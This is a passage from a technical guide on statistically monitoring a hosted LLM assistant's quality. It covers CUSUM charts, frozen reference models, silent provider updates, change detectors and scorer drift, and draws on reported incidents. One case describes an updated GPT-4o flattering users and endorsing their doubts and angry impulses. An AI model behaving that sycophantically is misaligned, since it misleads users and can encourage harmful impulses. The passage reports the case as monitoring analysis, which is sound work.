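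Cycles are easier to handle, because the owner can schedule the tests to cover them. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading measurements evenly over a full week or several weeks, at least daily and ideally every hour. The assistant's owner could send one of the 200 prompts every seven minutes, day and night. Each daily score would then cover the whole daily cycle, with no added delay.

Charting weekly averages removes a weekly cycle and weakens short-memory noise. At φ = 0.3, the correlation between consecutive weekly averages is only 0.05. However, the chart can raise an alarm only at the end of a week, and it takes about 20 days on average to detect a fall to 86%. To avoid waiting, the owner can compare each day's score with the baseline average for that weekday, although a 50-day baseline provides only about seven scores per weekday. Neither method removes slow wandering. At φ = 0.9,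 consecutive averages still have a correlation of 0.1 when each covers 58 days.

The best remedy for slow wandering is a frozen reference model, one that nobody changes, which answers the same prompts at the same times. The owner charts the difference between the two pass rates, so any disturbance that affects both models equally cancels, however long it lasts. This applies to hard prompts and to a scorer that has become stricter, as well as to busy servers. Miller recommends comparing models question by question and gives the variance of the difference as

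variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

If both models have a daily standard deviation of 2 points and their noise is independent, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The chart then takes 18 days to detect a 2-point fall from the band edge. If half of each model's variance instead comes from prompt difficulty that affects both equally, and the rest is independent, the difference's standard deviation falls to 2 points and the delay returns to 10 days. The main cost is the second set of daily answers. The owner can reduce the noise further by asking the reference model each question several times and averaging the results.

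Where the reference model runs determines which disturbances cancel. An open-weight model on the owner's machine can stay unchanged indefinitely. It controls for the prompts and the scorer, but not for load on the provider's servers, because it doesn't run on them. An older snapshot from the same provider may share that load, but the owner has to trust the provider not to change it.

A chart of the difference can also miss a decline that affects both models. If overloaded servers reduce both pass rates by 5 points, users get worse answers but the difference doesn't change. The owner should therefore keep a chart of the assistant's own pass rate, with a threshold high enough for its long-run variance, and use the difference to tell whether the cause is in the assistant or in something the two models share.

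## When the provider changes the model without notice

The assistant's owner rents its model from a provider, which can replace or alter it at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a publicly undisclosed change by the provider that materially affects what users see. The owner needs to notice such changes and know whether the monitor's false-alarm rate still applies afterwards.

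### What can change behind a stable name

Providers can retrain a model's weights or quantize them (store them at lower precision to save money). They can also change only the system around the weights. Abraham and Bucknall list the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question), safety filters, document retrieval, the routing of requests and the amount of computation allowed for each answer. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds the inference software and the hardware. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that an application can become less accurate, refuse requests that used to work, or produce output that other programs can no longer read.

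A model's name often stays the same when the provider changes the model. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", for example, pointed to ten successive releases over 19 months. A dated version name is safer, and all nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or otherwise versioned names. But none of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one in the published safety tests. Of seven companies that host other developers' models, only Together AI states the numerical precision of each model. Replicate, another host, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so users can tell whether it has changed. Six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, so owners should also read their contracts before they start testing.

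### Three documented cases

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults lowered the quality of Anthropic's Claude models. According to InfoQ (2025), one sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. A misconfiguration of servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some output, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Anthropic announced on 12 September in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that engineers had found the causes. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load".

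A fault that affects only some requests, like a drop confined to Portuguese prompts, is hard to see in an average. If 16% of the assistant's prompts were misrouted, the pass rate on those prompts would have to fall by 25 points to lower the overall pass rate by 4 points.

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its products, mainly the coding tool Claude Code:

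- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction to write less, which made the model's code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

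The API, which other companies' programs use to access the models, was unaffected, so anyone monitoring the same models through it would have seen no change. Even tests inside Claude Code would have missed the reasoning bug if each was run in a new session. The lower reasoning effort wasn't strictly a silent update, since Anthropic explained it in a message within the product, but users still complained.

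Anthropic's usual tests had shown no harm from the instruction to write less. Only a broader set of tests, run during the investigation, found a 3% drop on one test. If the assistant lost 3 points, the CUSUM chart tuned to the edge of the tolerance band would take 38 days on average to raise an alarm, but Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

The third case involved sycophancy, which none of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its offline tests looked good and the users in a small trial liked the new version, though some expert testers felt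 that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the old model the next day.

An accuracy monitor would probably have missed this update too. Even if an update lowered the assistant's pass rate by 4 points, the chart would have about a 7% chance of raising an alarm within four days. A daily pass rate based on 200 prompts is too noisy to catch moderate faults that the provider corrects within a week.

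### Detectors of any change

Change detectors are much faster because they test a simpler null hypothesis, that the model's output distribution is exactly the same as before, with no tolerance band. They can also use whichever prompts reveal a change most efficiently.

Early work relied on ordinary benchmarks. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported large shifts within months in how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved, though they compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. Frequent benchmarking is also expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

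Log-probability tracking costs far less. Before writing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x" and requests one token in reply. The returned log probabilities fluctuate even if the model stays the same, so the test averages each token's log probability over an earlier and a later group of requests. Its statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. A permutation test then shuffles the requests between the groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the original ones.

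In experiments on altered copies of five open models, this test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that use the model's text. The main limitation is access, since only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.)

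Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 at Fireworks. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply, so they had no confirmed changes to check the alarms against.

The alarm rule for these endpoints has no known false-alarm rate. Every hour, it compared the latest 24 requests with the previous 24 and reported a change if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. This threshold may be less strict than it sounds, because the standard deviation can be far too small. The rule calculated it from 100 consecutive hourly values, which overlap so much that they contain only about six days of data. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying a CUSUM instead,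 which would at least make the run length easier to study if the owner allows for the autocorrelation.

If an endpoint returns only text, the owner can detect changes with border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, but with a tie, rounding and other small disturbances determine the choice, so the reply varies. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change grows without limit if tokens are tied, and shrinks to zero if one token is the most likely.

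To find border inputs, their method sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one reply. It later samples the same prompts again. In its simplest form, it signals a change if a token appears in only one of the two samples. If k tokens are tied and equally likely, and the samples contain n₁ and n₂ independent replies, then

false-alarm probability ≤ k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

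With two tied tokens, 50 earlier replies and 3 new ones, the bound is 25%, because three replies are all the same one time in four. With ten new replies, it falls to 0.2%. Both figures are for a single check, so an owner who checks every day still needs a sequential rule.

In their live test, Chauvin and colleagues collected three new replies a day for each of up to five prompts. They counted a change only if the average difference stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four. They found eight changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, the replacement of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different 14-billion-parameter model. The two studies watched different endpoints and used different alarm rules, but their rates suggest that the assistant's owner should expect a change every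 5 to 14 months.

Both methods compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't show that the provider served the right model in the first place. The rank-based uniformity test can check this for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 ordinary prompts once to the provider and 100 times to a trusted local copy. They score every reply by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens, then find where the provider's score falls among the local scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two models are identical, these positions are spread evenly across the scale. They check this with the Cramér–von Mises test, which measures how far a sample departs from a given distribution.

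The test reliably detected hidden system prompts designed to disable a model's safety behaviour. It detected 4-bit quantization less reliably, and it detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral models no better than chance. It flagged Llama-3.2-3B at two commercial providers in 96% and 99% of trials. When Zhu and colleagues compared that model on two types of their own graphics processors, the test flagged a difference in 9.4% of 500 trials, above its nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Either the test raises slightly too many false alarms or it was detecting a real but trivial effect of the hardware.

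Stability Monitor, a system by Leshin and colleagues, needs neither log probabilities nor a local copy of the model. It sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts the replies into vectors, which together form a fingerprint. It measures the distance between each new fingerprint and a baseline, calculates a p-value by permutation, and accumulates the evidence over time using e-values, which the betting-based monitors also use. When the evidence passes a threshold, the system records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

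In controlled tests, the monitoring system detected a new model family, a new version, different inference software and 8-bit quantization at the first fingerprint after each change. It needed 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues used the system to monitor several providers of the same model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. It flagged a change in DeepInfra's version at nearly every fingerprint, but never in the version from Moonshot, the model's developer. A month later it flagged a change at Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

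Leshin and colleagues report neither the alarm threshold nor a long-run false-alarm rate. All the p-values since the last event share one baseline fingerprint, so an unlucky baseline lowers them all. If the system multiplied the resulting e-values as though the comparisons were independent, it would overstate the evidence.

| Method | What the owner needs | Requests per check | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
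| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities from the API | 1 an hour, pooled over 24 hours | Most endpoints don't return them |
| Border inputs | Text only | 15 (5 prompts, 3 times each) | About a quarter of endpoints had no usable prompts |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text and a trusted local copy | 100 | Mostly misses 8-bit quantization |
| Stability Monitor | Text only | 800 | Slow to notice a small change in temperature |

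Some trackers publish their results, so an owner may not have to run a detector. Stability Arena shows the events that Stability Monitor has recorded at each provider. AI Watchman, which Metaxa and Engler (2026) describe in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, queries models on hundreds of social topics every week. In September 2025, it measured a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion that disappeared a week later. Metaxa and Engler call their results preliminary. With hundreds of topics, some will show a one-week jump by chance.

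### Does the false-alarm rate survive an update?

Any real change makes a change detector's null hypothesis false. If the provider moves the assistant to new hardware and its answers shift slightly but remain just as good, any resulting alarm is a true detection, although the owner may consider it a nuisance. The stated false-alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to how many alarms the owner will get. With an ARL of 938 days, a detector raises about 0.4 false alarms a year, but at the rates the two studies measured, real changes would add 0.9 to 2.4 alarms a year.

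When a monitor has a tolerance band, its null hypothesis includes harmless updates. The CUSUM chart's ARL remains at least 938 days through any number of updates, as long as the mean stays inside the band and the threshold still suits the noise.

An update can break the second condition without changing the mean. Suppose the provider starts splitting requests between two groups of servers, one slightly better than the other, in proportions that vary from day to day. If this adds variation with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the total daily standard deviation rises from 2 points to 2.5. By Siegmund's formula, the ARL at the band edge falls from 938 days to about 180. An update that left the daily noise at 2 points but gave the scores an autocorrelation of 0.3 would reduce the ARL by about as much. The tests of Heinrichs and of Bastian and colleagues are also vulnerable, because they estimate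 the long-run variance from baseline scores collected before the update.

The betting-based monitor is the most robust of these methods because its bets on individual failures don't depend on the daily variance. But lasting differences between servers, like other causes of autocorrelation, can violate its assumption about each prompt's chance of failure.

After each known or suspected update, the owner of a CUSUM chart should re-estimate the standard deviation of the scores as well as check the mean. Thirty days of scores give an estimate of the standard deviation to within about 13%, which is enough to notice a large increase but not to detect a rise from 2 points to 2.5 with much confidence. Until more data arrive, the owner can raise the threshold as a precaution. For a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a threshold of about 15 points restores the average run length of 938 days at the edge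 of the tolerance band.

### How resetting the baseline hides a decline

If the owner measures a new baseline after every update and centres the tolerance band on it, the test can miss a large cumulative decline. Suppose the provider updates the model four times, three months apart, and the assistant's score drops 1.5 points each time. Each drop is smaller than the tolerated 2 points, so the score can fall 6 points in total without ever leaving the band.

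| Update | True mean afterwards | Band edge, baseline reset each time | Mean time to alarm, reset baseline | Mean time to alarm, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.5% | 88% | 9,200 days | 9,200 days |
| 2 | 87% | 86.5% | 9,200 days | 38 days |
| 3 | 85.5% | 85% | 9,200 days | 7 days |
| 4 | 84% | 83.5% | 9,200 days | 4 days |

The assistant ends the year 6 points worse than at launch. If it answers 5,000 questions a day, it now fails 300 more each day. The chart with the reset baseline has only about a 4% chance of having raised an alarm by then. With the baseline fixed at 90%, the chart would probably raise an alarm within three months of the second update, and almost certainly within a few weeks of the third.

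A false alarm follows a run of unluckily low scores. If the owner includes those scores when resetting the baseline, the new band will be too low, so the new baseline should use only scores collected after the alarm.

Other measures of change have the same weakness if they compare each version only with the previous one. *RADE* (2026) proposes testing every update on a fixed set of requests and measuring the share on which the system's decision changes, for example from answering to refusing. If each of four updates changes the decision on 5% of requests, the latest version could differ from the first on as many as 20%, or on none if later updates undo earlier ones. Measuring the total change requires comparing the latest version directly with the first. Stability Monitor also replaces its baseline after each event, so its log counts the changes but doesn't show how far the model has moved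 in total. Its owner could also keep the original fingerprint and compare every new one with it.

Disclosure rules can also miss gradual drift. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to re-evaluate a model when a change shifts its capabilities or refusals beyond a set threshold. If regulators apply the threshold to each change separately, a provider could make many small changes that together exceed it without having to re-evaluate the model.

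The remedy is a fixed anchor, a reference level that stays at its launch value unless the owner deliberately accepts a different one. For the assistant, the anchor is the original 90% baseline, with the band edge at 88%. The owner can also add a second chart with a movable baseline. If one update raises the pass rate to 94% and a later one lowers it to 90%, the fixed chart correctly raises no alarm, but the second chart can detect that users have lost the 4 points they had become used to. Only the fixed chart protects against a gradual decline, so the owner should never reset it automatically.

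A fixed anchor works only if the prompts come from the same pool and the scorer applies the same standard throughout, so that a score of 90% keeps the same meaning. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may optimise for known test sets while the model drifts elsewhere, which is a risk of using one pool for years. The owner should therefore keep the prompts private and run old and new prompts side by side before replacing any.

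### When the scorer changes

If the scorer is also a hosted language model, its provider can update it without notice too. A more lenient scorer is more dangerous than a stricter one because it can hide a real decline. If the assistant's pass rate falls from 90% to 86% but the new scorer's leniency adds 4 points, the measured rate stays at 90% and no chart will raise an alarm.

Newer scorers aren't reliably better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive models as judges of the same answers. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters clearly improved the judgments. No step between neighbouring MiniMax M2 releases clearly improved them.

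Rescoring stored answers can reveal a change in the scorer, even if nobody has labelled the answers. Suppose the owner runs the current scorer on 2,000 answers that were first scored in the baseline period. If 3% of the answers change from pass to fail and 1% change from fail to pass, the measured pass rate falls by 2 points, with a standard error of 0.45 points. This shows that the scorer has changed, but people have to read the answers whose marks changed to decide which version is right.

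The owner has to save the assistant's answers when it gives them because, as Metaxa and Engler point out, nobody can find out later how a model would have answered a question it wasn't asked at the time. The 73,000 test answers the assistant produces each year take up very little space as text.

How often to re-score the stored answers depends on how small a change the owner wants to detect. Li, whose monitor runs separate betting-based tests on the judge and on the system the judge scores, tested a real switch of judge from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The new judge was more lenient on most criteria, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 stored answers and one re-scored for every five new items, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs, after about 500 items. With 50 stored answers and one re-scored for every 20 new items, it detected the switch in only 4 of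 60. On a second data set, of text summaries, the first setup detected it in 50 of 60 runs. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, detected the switch in only 8% of runs on the first data set when its threshold was calibrated on streams without drift.

Li also gave the original judge a stricter prompt, which lowered most of its scores and sometimes set off the system alarm. The monitor attributes a system alarm to the judge if the alarm from the stored answers comes before it or at most 300 items after it. This rule gave the intended verdict in 110 of 120 runs. In half of those runs the system had also got worse, but the rule reports only the judge's change, so the owner needs to test the system again after fixing the judge.

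*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends different responses depending on how a judge has changed. If only the overall level of the scores has moved, a simple correction is enough. If the ranking of answers has changed, no single correction can restore the old scores, and the owner has to score the answers again. If the new judge's scores no longer separate good answers from bad, the owner shouldn't use them.

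Stored answers also let the owner safely reset the baseline after the scorer changes. Suppose the old scorer passed 90% of the baseline answers and the new one passes 87% of them, so the baseline on the new scale is 87%. If the assistant's current answers score 84% on that scale, the assistant has lost about 3 points since launch. Using 84% as the new baseline would hide this loss. The calculation assumes that the new scorer scores old and new answers alike, so people should still label some recent answers.

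An open-weight scorer run on the owner's machine avoids silent updates, as long as the owner also freezes its prompt and software. For measuring the assistant's pass rate, this is worth some loss in the scorer's quality, because stable errors are easier to correct for than errors that change without warning.

### Pairing a change detector with a behaviour monitor

A change detector quickly shows that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. A behaviour monitor such as the CUSUM chart measures the behaviour that matters, but takes longer to detect a change. Chauvin and colleagues, in their work on log probabilities, suggest running a cheap detector often and investigating further when it raises an alarm.

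The assistant's owner could check for changes every hour and, after an alarm, run 3,000 fresh prompts at once instead of waiting for the daily 200. If the owner fails the assistant when its average is below 87%, an assistant at the band edge of 88% has about a 5% chance of failing, and one that has fallen to 86% has about a 5% chance of passing. The owner gets an answer within a day, while the CUSUM chart takes 10 days or more. At 2.4 changes a year, the extra tests need about 7,200 prompts a year, a tenth of what the daily tests use.

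With 2.4 extra tests a year at a 5% false-alarm rate each, the extra tests can add as much as 12 percentage points to the chance of a false alarm within a year if the assistant stays at the band edge. The 5% holds for each test because the detector uses different requests from the behaviour test, so its alarms are no more likely on days when the pass rate is low by chance. The false-alarm rate would be higher if the owner instead ran the extra test whenever recent scores looked low and included those scores in the average.

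The daily chart has to keep running even when the detector raises no alarm, because a detector connected to the provider's API can't detect changes in the assistant's own system prompt, its document index or its users' questions. Detectors that check only the first token can also miss changes that appear later in an answer, such as shorter replies caused by a changed setting. To cover the whole system, the behaviour monitor should send its prompts through the product customers use, including some in long or resumed conversations.

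On an endpoint as unstable as DeepInfra's was in November 2025, the detector would trigger an extra test at almost every check, so the owner would do better to ignore it and run more prompts every day, or to change hosts. On a stable endpoint, the detector can also show whether the provider changed the model during the baseline period, before the owner's charts are running.

If the provider offers dated versions, the owner can test an update before adopting it. *Test Before You Deploy* calls this a compatibility gate. The new version must meet set standards for safety and performance, and if it fails, the application stays on the old one until someone has reviewed the results. The gate should compare each candidate with the fixed anchor, because a series of updates that are each slightly worse than the last would otherwise pass. The gate works only for updates that the provider announces,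 so the hourly detector and the daily chart are still necessary.

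## Testing the monitor and acting on an alarm

The ARL of 938 days at the band edge is calculated from a formula, and baseline errors, autocorrelation and silent updates can make the actual ARL shorter. Before relying on the chart, the assistant's owner should therefore test it on the assistant's own scores and decide how to respond to an alarm.

### Replaying stable history

The simplest test is to run the chart on past scores from a period when nothing changed and count the alarms. A short history reveals only large errors. A chart with an ARL of 938 days has a 90% chance of raising no alarm in 100 days, but a chart with an ARL of 100 days still has a 37% chance. At 95% confidence, 100 days without an alarm rule out only ARLs below about 33 days. To show that the ARL is at least 938 days, the owner would need about 2,800 days without an alarm, or nearly eight years.

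A replay at the 90% baseline is even less informative, because the ARL of 938 days applies at the band edge of 88%. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, the ARL at the band edge is only about 100 days, but at the baseline the same chart would run for two years or more on average without a false alarm. The owner should therefore lower the old scores to the band edge before the replay. Changing a random 2.2% of the passes to fails lowers the pass rate from 90% to 88%.

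The choice of history can also bias the result. If the owner leaves out weeks just because they looked bad, the replay no longer contains the runs of low scores that cause false alarms. The owner should therefore exclude only weeks with a known fault.

The owner can get longer streams by resampling the history with the block bootstrap, using seven-day blocks. Each simulated stream should begin with its own baseline period, which the program uses to set up the chart, so that the results include baseline error. The standard deviation of the run lengths is about equal to their mean, so 1,000 streams give an estimate of the ARL with a standard error of about 3%. That figure covers only the randomness of the simulation, not any conditions missing from the original 100 days.

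The owner should report the distribution of run lengths as well as the mean. With an ARL of 938 days, about a tenth of runs end within 99 days, half end within 650, and a tenth last longer than 2,160. The distribution matters most when the baseline is short, because a few very long runs can then inflate the mean.

### Injecting changes

The owner also needs to check that the chart raises an alarm for unacceptable drops but not for tolerable ones. Changing 1.7% of passes to fails lowers the assistant's pass rate to 88.5%, just inside the band, so any alarm is false. Changing 4.4% lowers it to 86%, which the chart must detect. Siegmund's formula predicts an average time to alarm of about 9,200 days in the first case and 10 days in the second.

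Changing the marks tests only the chart. To test the scorer as well, the owner can replace some good answers with answers that people have judged bad.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) used injection to compare 14 detectors on seven real data sets in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*. They shuffled each data set, inserted an abrupt or gradual change at a random point, and repeated this many times. An alarm counted as correct only if it came between the start of the change and a fixed deadline after its end. An owner with a tolerance band would have to adapt this rule so that an alarm after a change inside the band counts as false. Shuffling also removes autocorrelation, so the test understates the false-alarm rate of a CUSUM on autocorrelated scores. Injecting the changes into block-resampled streams avoids this problem.

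Cerqueira and colleagues chose each detector's settings using all the data sets but one, then tested them on the one left out. The assistant's owner can similarly set the threshold using one part of the history and test it on another.

Detection delay also depends on the day of the injection. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, simulated four detection rules with the same ARL of 1,000 observations. All four were slowest when the change came at the start, because their statistics began far from the threshold. The CUSUM had the shortest delay in this worst case, but the others were faster for many later changes. The owner should therefore inject changes on many days, including the first.

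### Why average delay can mislead

In *KAISEN*, a system for auditing clinical risk models, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested a CUSUM on simulated patients. The score, calculated for successive windows of 1,200 patients, was the gap in error rates between commercially insured patients and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes). Each of the 48 runs had 8 baseline windows, 12 more without a change, and 20 after an injected shift that widened the gap. The threshold was a multiple of the baseline standard deviation σ, subject to a minimum.

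The table gives their results, plus a column in which each missed shift counts as a lag of 20 windows, the shortest possible lag for a missed shift.

| Threshold | Shifts detected | Mean lag, detected shifts only | Mean lag, misses included | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 4.2 windows | 59 | 11 | 10 windows |
| 6σ | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 5.4 windows | 27 | 5 | 21 windows |
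| 8σ | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 6.4 windows | 11 | 3 | 52 windows |

As Roy and colleagues point out, a lag calculated only from detected shifts makes a strict threshold look better than it is, because the average leaves out the shifts it misses. The mean lag can even fall while detection gets worse. Suppose a chart detects five shifts after 1, 2, 3, 10 and 14 windows, a mean of 6. If a stricter threshold delays the first three detections by one window each and misses the other two shifts, the mean lag falls to 3.

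The ARL of 21 windows at the 6σ setting is also misleading, because it averages over a few runs with several false alarms each and many runs with none. It is the number of windows without a change, 576, divided by the 27 false alarms. If every run had that ARL, about 21 of the 48 runs would have produced a false alarm, but all 27 false alarms came from five runs.

All 27 false alarms came from one of the three random seeds used to generate the patients, and seven of the eight misses came from another. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one group of patients may not suit another. The short baseline of eight windows probably contributed. The scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the baseline mean has a standard error of 0.018, more than three times the chart's reference value of 0.005. If the estimated baseline is two standard errors too low, the chart's sum rises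 by about 0.03 per window even when nothing has changed, and reaches the average threshold of 0.31 in about ten windows.

Itkin's monitor looks for the start of a hallucination within an answer. At an ARL of 100 tokens, the neural-network CUSUM caught 24% of hallucinations, with an average delay of 11.5 tokens. Itkin also calculated the delay with missed hallucinations and early alarms included, counting each as all the tokens from the start of the hallucination to the end of the answer. The average delays were then 56 to 66 tokens.

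### Measuring false alarms

To measure the ARL, Itkin joined 1,757 answers without hallucinations into one continuous stream, reset the detector after each alarm, and divided the number of tokens by the number of alarms. Another possible measure, the share of these answers with at least one false alarm, depends on their length, so the same detector would look better on shorter answers. The answers average about 120 tokens, so with an ARL of 100 tokens, roughly 70% of them would contain a false alarm. Reducing that share to 1% would require an ARL of about 12,000 tokens.

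The assistant's owner would face the same problem if they restarted the chart every month and reported the share of months with a false alarm. At the band edge, that share is 3%, but the same chart would have a false alarm in 9% of quarters. The average run length (ARL) doesn't depend on the choice of period, and a reader who knows the length of an answer or reporting period can convert it into the share with a false alarm.

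*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* counts false alarms over 30 simulated days on which the data never changed. The population stability index, which compares histograms of a model's inputs, raised a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 samples, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on fewer than two with batches of 200. The usual alarm limit of 0.2 is the same for every batch size, but the index tends to be higher for small batches. With ten histogram bins, it averages about 9 divided by the batch size even when nothing has changed, or 0.18 for a batch of 50.

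The paper's other results are less convincing. It says a Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms, but its published counts are identical with and without the correction. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, gave at most 0.4 false-alarm days in 30. A single daily test at the 5% level should give about 1.5, so this test was probably not running at its stated level.

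Measured detection rates mean little without the false-alarm rate. In one of Li's experiments, a z-test repeated after every score raised an alarm in all 60 streams in which the judge changed, but 16 of those alarms came before the change. Li's betting-based monitor raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 unchanged streams. The stated limit on its false-alarm rate was 10%, and 60 streams are too few to show that the true rate is much lower.

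*What Changed?* (2026) compares detectors after trying to adjust each one so that it raises no false alarms on unchanged data. DDM and EDDM, two popular detectors that track a model's errors, raised false alarms at every setting tried. The Page–Hinkley test stopped raising them only at a threshold so high that it missed every change in one of the benchmarks. A betting-based monitor raised no false alarms and took about 20% longer to detect changes. The comparison used ten random seeds, and zero false alarms in ten streams is compatible with a true rate of 26% per stream.

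### Keeping the false-alarm rate constant at each step

A CUSUM with a fixed threshold has a false-alarm rate that changes if the number of prompts varies from day to day. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, solve this problem for a chart that checks whether events happen as often as a model predicts. For each predicted probability p, the chart considers a distorted version,

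g(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here δ multiplies the odds and γ makes the predictions more or less extreme. For example, the event has twice the predicted odds when δ = 2 and γ = 1. The CUSUM adds up the log-likelihood ratio of each outcome under g(p) versus p.

A program recalculates the alarm limit at every step:

1. It simulates 5,000 sets of outcomes on the assumption that the predictions are correct, and updates 5,000 simulated CUSUMs.
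2. It sets the limit at the value that a chosen share α of these CUSUMs exceed.
3. It discards the ones above the limit and draws the starting values for the next step from the rest.

If there has been no alarm so far, the chance of a false alarm at the next step is therefore always about α, and the ARL is about 1/α. In simulations with α = 1/200, the mean run length was between 205 and 234 steps (200 in theory), and the median was between 145 and 169 (138 in theory). Franck and colleagues attribute the difference to the yes-or-no outcomes, which allow the CUSUM to take only certain values.

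They also tried the chart on an image classifier trained without any birds or planes. The chart signalled on the 33rd image after these began to appear. Since α was 1 in 100,000 and the program simulated 100,000 CUSUMs, each limit depended on roughly one simulated value, so the limits here were imprecise.

The assistant's owner could use the same method by simulating failures at the band edge, where 12% of prompts fail. For an ARL of 938 days, α is 1/938. Only about five of 5,000 simulated charts would exceed the limit each day, so 100,000 charts would be better. The simulation assumes independent outcomes.

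### Watching many scores at once

Suppose an owner has 20 independent charts for different languages, topics and kinds of error, each with an ARL of 938 days. A false alarm then comes about every 47 days, or nearly eight times a year. If the charts share prompts or a scorer, the false alarms tend to come at around the same time, but the average number per year stays the same.

The owner can raise every threshold until the 20 charts together have an average run length (ARL) of 938 days. Each chart then needs an ARL of 18,760 days, which requires a threshold of 16 points instead of 10. At this higher threshold, a fall from the band edge to 86% takes 16 days to detect instead of 10.

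Another aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no monitor with a finite ARL can guarantee a low share at every stopping time. If nothing has changed and the owner stops at the first alarm, every alarm raised by then is false, however long the wait. They therefore let the limit on this share grow with time. At level α, the limit is α times the expected number of days of monitoring.

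Their method runs an e-detector, the restarted bet described earlier, on each of K streams and ranks the streams by wealth. It finds the largest r for which the r richest streams each have at least K/(αr) dollars, then raises an alarm on those r streams. With 20 streams and α = 1/938, a stream that changes alone needs $18,760, but ten streams that change together need only $1,876 each. At the growth rate calculated earlier for a drop to 86%, reaching these thresholds takes about 27 days for one stream and 21 days for ten. If every stream had to reach $18,760, it would take about 27 days in both cases.

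The lower threshold also makes an unchanged stream more likely to join the list. If ten streams have changed, the guaranteed mean time to the first false alarm among the others falls from 938 days to 85, whereas it stays at 938 with the common threshold. Controlling the share suits an owner who expects one provider update to affect many streams and will investigate them together. The common threshold is safer if each alarm leads to a separate, disruptive action, such as withdrawing the assistant in one language. Neither method requires the streams to be independent, as long as each bet stays fair given the results of all the streams.

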